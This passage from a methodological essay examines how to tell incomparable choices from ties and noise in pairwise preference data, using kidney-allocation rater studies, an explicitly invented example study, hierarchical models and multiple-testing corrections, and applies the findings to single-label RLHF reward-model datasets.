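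They tested this on translation and summarization. For each sentence to translate, they generated 32 translations, scored them automatically, and treated the two with the closest scores as a tie. Adding such pairs to the standard method's training data, with the slightly better response marked as the winner, made the models perform worse. The new versions, which took the pairs as ties, avoided this loss, and their models stayed closer to the original model.

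Liu and colleagues used the Rao–Kupper model for reward learning and obtained better results than with Bradley–Terry on data that included ties. However, language models labelled the ties, and Liu and colleagues name the lack of human-labelled ties as the main limitation of their work.

These experiments support using ties when two responses are about equally good. They do not show what to do with incomparable responses, because Chen and colleagues created their ties by selecting responses with similar scores. Suppose one response is more helpful and the other is safer, and a rater cannot rank them. Recording a tie would train the model to give them equal scores. If the first response then became slightly more helpful, the model would score it higher, although the rater might still be unable to rank the two.

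The July 2026 papers propose ways to represent such conflicts but have not tested them by training language models on human answers. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) came closer, using data from McElfresh and colleagues' second study. The researchers first gave kidney choices with a coin-flip option to nine language models released in 2024 and 2025. The models chose the coin flip much less often than people did, and replacing that option with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference. Newer models may behave differently.

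Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller open models on 30 answers from each of the 132 people who could flip a coin, and tested them on each person's other ten. The best of these models predicted 66 percent of the answers correctly, up from 45 percent before training. None of the models flipped a coin before training. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60 percent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75 percent of people's coin flips.

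The task may explain part of this failure. The prompts described the two patients but not the rater, so the models had no information about how often that rater flipped coins. A simple decision tree trained on the same answers reached 64 percent accuracy. To learn when a particular rater abstains, a model would need that rater's other answers, including answers on pairs with similar gaps but different amounts of conflict.

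## A combined design and how to analyse it

Each test described so far cannot rule out at least one rival explanation. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a pair of patients when a rater who is forced to choose picks each one equally often. "Frame swap" means a change of wording, and "higher stakes" means ten patients on each side instead of one. An asterisk marks a prediction that matches the incomparability row, so the test cannot distinguish that explanation from incomparability.

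| Explanation | Repetition | Later in the session | Frame swap | Small improvement | Higher stakes | Separate answer options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close ranking with ordinary error | wavers* | little change* | small shift | improved patient wins | answers settle | A, B or "equal" |
| Fatigue or inattention | wavers, even on easy pairs | more errors, even on easy pairs | small shift | little effect* | answers settle if effort returns | scattered, even on placebo pairs |
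| Pull of the wording | steady until the wording changes | little change* | same shift on every pair | usual effect in log-odds | answers settle | A or B |
| Indifference | wavers* | little change* | can be large* | improved patient wins | stays split* | "equal" |
| Complete ranking, noisy pair | wavers* | little change* | small shift | little effect* | answers settle, unless the noise grows too | A or B, perhaps "cannot rank"* |
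| Incomparability | wavers | little change | can be large | little effect | stays split | "cannot rank" |

Every column has an asterisk, so no single test can identify incomparability. Indifference differs from incomparability only under small improvements and separate answer options. A complete ranking with a noisy pair can match incomparability in both of those columns, and at best differs from it under frame swaps and higher stakes. A convincing case therefore needs one test from each group, run on the same raters and pairs. Cettolin and Riedl partly did this when they changed the prize for betting on the unknown urn and found that people's answers kept the same pattern.

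The last row assumes that raters without a ranking answer haphazardly. If they used a fixed tie-breaker instead, their answers would look like a firm preference in most of these columns.

### An invented study

The following study and its results are invented. Four hundred raters first judge 60 different pairs of kidney patients, and the experimenter uses these judgments to estimate each rater's weights. The experimenter then tailors the remaining pairs to each rater. For someone who seems to count a year of waiting as five years of life, these pairs could look like this.

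| Type of pair | Patient A | Patient B | Improved version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | gains 20 years, waited 7 | gains 10 years, waited 3 | B gains one more year |
| Placebo | gains 5 years, waited 7 | identical to A | A gains one more year |
| Close, low conflict | gains 5 years, waited 3.5 | gains 7.5 years, waited 3 | A gains one more year |
| Close, high conflict | gains 5 years, waited 7 | gains 25 years, waited 3 | A gains one more year |

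The two close pairs both have an estimated gap of zero, but the opposing considerations are eight times as large in the second. Patient A gains five years in both, so an extra year should be worth about the same. The improved placebo pair compares A+ with A to test whether raters notice and value the extra year. In the easy pair, the extra year goes to the weaker patient and should have no effect.

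There are four pairs of each type, which makes 32 questions including the improved versions. Each rater completes four sessions at least two days apart, and every question appears twice per session with the sides swapped. Two sessions use forced choice, and two also offer "equal" and "I cannot rank them". Within each format, the introduction to one session stresses the long wait for a kidney, and the introduction to the other stresses medical benefit. Each rater gets the four sessions in a random order. Half of the raters, chosen at random, allocate ten kidneys at a time.

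Recruitment would be expensive. If people completed all five sessions at the same rate as in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, the experimenter would have to recruit about 4,300 people to end up with 400.

The instructions should also say that each question concerns a different hospital. Flanigan and Si point out that some people's priorities apply to a whole set of decisions, such as not letting harm fall disproportionately on one group. A rater with such a priority might choose A the first time and B the second to keep things even. If raters answered independently, with a fixed probability of choosing A, they would switch at most 50 percent of the time. A higher rate, after allowing for side preferences, would suggest that they are balancing their answers.

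Matching on an estimated gap can also make the small-improvement test seem to fail when the match is poor. Suppose the estimated weights are typically wrong by 0.5, which makes the gap wrong by 0.25 life-years for the low-conflict pair and 2 life-years for the high-conflict pair. If one life-year is enough for A+ to beat A 88 percent of the time, raters with complete rankings and ordinary error would choose A+ over B in the high-conflict pair only about 68 percent of the time, because many of them would have a firm preference that one extra year could not overturn. However, these raters would change their answers within a session less than 20 percent of the time, so the repeats can reveal the problem.

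### One pair that passes and one that does not

The table compares two high-conflict pairs from this study with a low-conflict pair, which is in the first column of results. Years of life conflict with years of waiting in pair X and with the risk of rejecting the kidney in pair Y. All rows except the one about ten patients come from the 200 raters who allocated one kidney at a time.

| Invented result | Low conflict | Pair X | Pair Y |
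| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names A when forced | 50% | 51% | 52% |
| Changes answer within a session | 43% | 44% | 43% |
| Names A+ over A | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Names A+ over B | 84% | 54% | 81% |
| Names A under each introduction | 54%, 46% | 64%, 38% | 56%, 48% |
| Changes answer with ten patients a side | 14% | 43% | 16% |
| Answers "equal" | 33% | 7% | 31% |
| Answers "I cannot rank them" | 4% | 36% | 6% |
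| "I cannot rank them", A+ against B | 2% | 34% | 3% |

The raters misjudged 2 percent of easy pairs in the first half of a session and 3 percent in the second, and they called 94 percent of placebo pairs equal. Fatigue and inattention are therefore poor explanations for their wavering on any of the three close pairs.

Pair Y has large opposing considerations but does not pass. A+ beats B only three percentage points less often than in the low-conflict pair. That difference would not be significant even if all 800 answers to each question were independent (p ≈ 0.11). Changing the introduction has the same modest effect on both pairs. With ten patients on each side, most raters settle on an answer, so they probably had a slight preference that ordinary error was hiding. Raters seem to trade life-years against the risk of rejection at a fairly definite rate.

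In pair X, the extra year hardly helps A, although the same raters nearly always prefer A+ to A. They also still answer "cannot rank" after the improvement, which is evidence against indifference. If they had complete rankings, comparing A+ with B would have to be about 12 times as noisy as comparing A+ with A, whereas the ratio for the rectangles was only 2.4. The noise would also have to grow with the number of patients to explain why answers stay split with ten patients on each side. It would not explain why the wording matters more here, since extra noise should make the effect of wording smaller. The 54 percent is close to what a rater would produce by drawing a new weight between 2 and 8 for each answer, because A+ is ahead whenever the weight exceeds 4.75.

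The experimenter should fix the rule for passing before seeing any data. For example, a pair might pass only if A+ beats B less often than in the low-conflict pairs, the wording has a larger effect, and more raters answer "I cannot rank them" after the improvement. Requiring a pair to pass every test at the 5 percent level keeps the chance of a false pass at or below 5 percent if any of the conditions is false. Requiring it to pass only one test would make false passes more common.

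### A hierarchical model of the answers

The percentages above average over raters, introductions and sessions. A statistical model can estimate all of these influences together. For the forced answers, it could be

log-odds of A = λt × (g + h + v·x) / σ + b·s + f·z.

- g is the rater's usual gap between the two patients.
- h is the change in that gap during one session, which allows for changes of mind.
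- v is the value the rater places on the improvement, with x = 1 if A is improved and 0 otherwise.
- σ is the noise for the pair, and λt is the scale at question t, which falls if raters tire.
- b·s and f·z are the effects of side and wording, as before.

Estimating every quantity separately for every rater would take far more answers than people will give. In a hierarchical model, the analyst assumes that the raters' values of g, h, v and b come from distributions across the population, and estimates those distributions too. Each rater's estimate is then a weighted average of what their own answers suggest and the population average. If raters' log-odds on a pair have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a rater gives four answers, those answers get about 20 percent of the weight and the population average gets 80 percent. With 40 answers, the rater's own answers would get about 71 percent.

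Rater effects are worth including because some people are more consistent in their judgments than others. Keswani and colleagues found significant differences in stability between participants even after controlling for difficulty, entropy and response time.

The analyst fits three versions of the model. "Conflict" here is the total weight of the considerations that favour the weaker patient.

| Version | Noise σ | Effect of wording f | "I cannot rank them" |
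| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common noise | the same for every pair | the same for every pair | more likely on close pairs |
| Pair-specific noise | free to differ between pairs | the same for every pair | more likely on close pairs |
| Conflict | grows with conflict | grows with conflict | grows with conflict |

### Predicting answers the models have not seen

A more flexible model will fit its training data at least as well as a simpler one, so the analyst should compare the models' predictions for held-out answers. For A+ against B in pair X, a common-noise model trained on the other answers would predict that A+ wins about 86 percent of the time, but the raters chose A+ only 54 percent of the time. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to their answers is therefore about 37 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

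Pair-specific noise matches the conflict model much more closely. If it predicts 55 percent and the conflict model predicts 54 percent, the expected difference in log-likelihood is only 0.16 even with 800 answers, far too small to choose between them. This agrees with the result by Benavoli and colleagues that forced answers from a rater with two conflicting utilities can look like Thurstone errors with pair-specific noise.

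Holding out entire pairs makes the comparison more demanding. A model that gives each pair its own noise has no specific estimate for a pair left out of the fitting data, whereas the conflict model can calculate one from the patients' features. But a complete-ranking model could also let noise depend on the features, and the two models would again predict nearly the same forced answers. The comparison would then have to rely on the effect of wording and the "cannot rank" answers, so the held-out data should include both.

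Before collecting any data, the analyst should check that the comparison can tell the three models apart. They simulate many data sets from each model, using the planned numbers of raters and questions, fit all three models to every data set, and count how often the comparison selects the model that produced the data. If it often selects pair-specific noise for data from the conflict model, the same result in the real study will be weak evidence for pair-specific noise.

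*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) reports a simulation of this kind for a related problem. The simulated raters disagreed because of random noise, because different people had stable opposing preferences, or because many had no strict preference. The shares of forced answers were the same in all three cases, so a method that used only single forced answers did little better than chance. Adding repeats from the same rater revealed the stable disagreement, but the method still confused noise with the lack of a strict preference. Allowing abstentions instead revealed the missing preferences but did not separate noise from stable disagreement. The method could reliably identify all three causes only with both repeats and abstentions.

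Saravanan and colleagues' result supports including repeats and extra answers in the same study. But they grouped ties, refusals and incomparability together and generated the data from their own assumptions, so their result doesn't establish that the three models above are recoverable.

### Testing many pairs

If an experimenter tests 20 pairs at the 5 percent level and none is incomparable, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 percent, assuming independent tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so each pair needs a p-value below 0.0025.

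The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the pairs that pass. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th of m with 0.05 × k/m. Suppose four pairs have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.21. The thresholds are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the first three pairs pass. Only the first two would pass under Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg is reasonable for choosing pairs to study further, but Bonferroni is safer for claiming that a particular pair is incomparable.

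The number of answers needed also depends on what is being measured, and counting "cannot rank" answers takes far fewer than estimating stable disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues derive sample sizes that guarantee a 95 percent probability of classifying every pair correctly. For 20 pairs whose true values are all at least 0.2 from the cut-offs, the formulas require about 390 answers per pair to measure how often raters abstain, but about 6,200 repeated pairs of answers and 25,000 single answers to measure stable disagreement. These worst-case sample sizes are very cautious, since Saravanan and colleagues' simulations needed no more than 64 repeats per pair and 512 single answers.

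### How many answers one person would have to give

Suppose the experimenter wants to know whether a rater chooses A 60 percent of the time or is evenly split. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if

n = (1.96 × √0.25 + 0.84 × √0.24)² / 0.10² ≈ 194.

The 194 answers must be independent and all to one question. A rater in the invented study gives four forced answers to each question, two per forced-choice session, so 194 answers would take 97 such sessions. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 pairs, n rises to about 370.

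Pooling answers from many raters can provide a large enough sample. If all the answers were independent, 196 would be enough, or four from each of 49 raters. But answers from the same person are usually correlated. At an even split, a switching rate of 44 percent implies a correlation of 0.12, which raises the requirement to 264 answers, or four from each of 66 raters.

However, the pooled answers support a weaker claim. The improvement raises A's share by 3 points in pair X and by 34 points in the low-conflict pair. The same 3-point rise could occur if one rater in eleven can rank the patients and responds to the extra year in the usual way while the others do not respond at all, or if everyone responds a little.

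Four answers are also too few to tell which kind of rater someone is. A person who would choose A+ over B 84 percent of the time has a 12 percent chance of choosing it no more than twice in four answers. Someone who would choose it 54 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of choosing it at least three times. Keswani and colleagues similarly concluded that it is hard to identify why an individual's preferences change, even with answers from several sessions.

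Larger differences are easier to detect. To tell 54 percent from 84 percent with the same power, a rater would need to answer each of the two questions about 37 times. The experimenter could also pool one rater's answers across all the high-conflict pairs and compare them with that rater's answers on the low-conflict pairs. This would support a claim about how the rater handles conflict in general, but not about whether they can rank pair X.

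### AI preference data with one label per pair

Most reward model training data contain a single forced answer to each question. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that each item is typically a unique combination of a prompt and a response, so developers fit a function that predicts the value of any response from its text instead of estimating each value separately. The values are meaningful only where similar comparisons connect the responses. If raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data do not show how a poem compares with a piece of code.

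Adding raters cannot make up for the missing repeats. Saravanan and colleagues prove that if the dataset does not link answers by the same rater, an even split fits ordinary noise, firm disagreement between raters and a lack of strict preferences equally well. A test that uses only the labels to tell any two of these cases apart must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

Even this result depends on a favourable assumption about the forced answers, that raters without a strict preference choose each response with equal probability. If they tend to pick the longer response, say, the labels may not reveal which response more people prefer. For example, A could get a 60 percent share if 20 percent of raters have no preference and always pick A, while the rest divide equally.

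Single comparisons can also misrank options by average utility when users differ in how strongly they prefer one option. Suppose 70 percent of users favour A by 1 in log-odds and 30 percent favour B by 3. A will win about 53 percent of single comparisons, although the average gap favours B by 0.2. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that recovering the ranking by average utility requires repeated comparisons by the same user on the same task, and that the required number grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility. One early dataset from LM Arena, a website where users vote between two models' responses, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average. The paper's method also assumes that every user follows Bradley–Terry, so it does not test for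 incomparability.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also states that expected reward cannot be learned from anonymous preferences. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise answers alone cannot identify the mix of rater types, and doing so requires rankings of three or more responses.

Single labels can still show which kinds of response win more often and, if the dataset records the layout, whether raters favour one side. If the dataset also identifies raters who judged many different pairs, an analyst can estimate how much weight each rater gives to a chosen set of features and treat similar pairs as approximate repeats. But the analyst then has to assume that those features capture everything the rater cares about, because a missing feature would look like noise.

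Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for approximate repeats in two datasets of ratings on 100-point scales, because more widely used datasets lack repeated items, alternative wordings or records of time. In one, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person rated an identical prompt and response at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", answers with no opinion behind them, because the content gave no plausible basis for a stable preference. This classification relies on their reading of the content, and inattention or loose use of the scale could produce the same ratings.

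In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people with less consistent ratings judged prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the less consistent people reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that ordinary noise models are poorly suited to inconsistency that leans in one direction. Part of the pattern could be a ceiling effect, though, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

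They also argue that even a small set of repeated items would help. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected one with only ten people, who judged the same pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. If all the changes were independent errors in choosing between two responses, the error rate would be 20 percent. That estimate is imprecise because the form also allowed "about the same" and so few people took part. The researchers then tested models only on pairs where raters had called one response "much better", because the "slightly better" answers were less consistent. This gives a cleaner training signal, but it also removes the pairs most likely to be incomparable.

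A developer with 100,000 single labels could ask the same raters to judge 500 of the pairs again, with the sides swapped and with separate buttons for "equal" and "I cannot rank them". Half of the 500 could first appear again in the original forced format, to separate the effects of the two changes. If raters switched their answers on 30 percent of pairs, those 250 repeats would measure that rate to within about 6 percentage points. The extra buttons would show how often raters had given a single label without having a preference.
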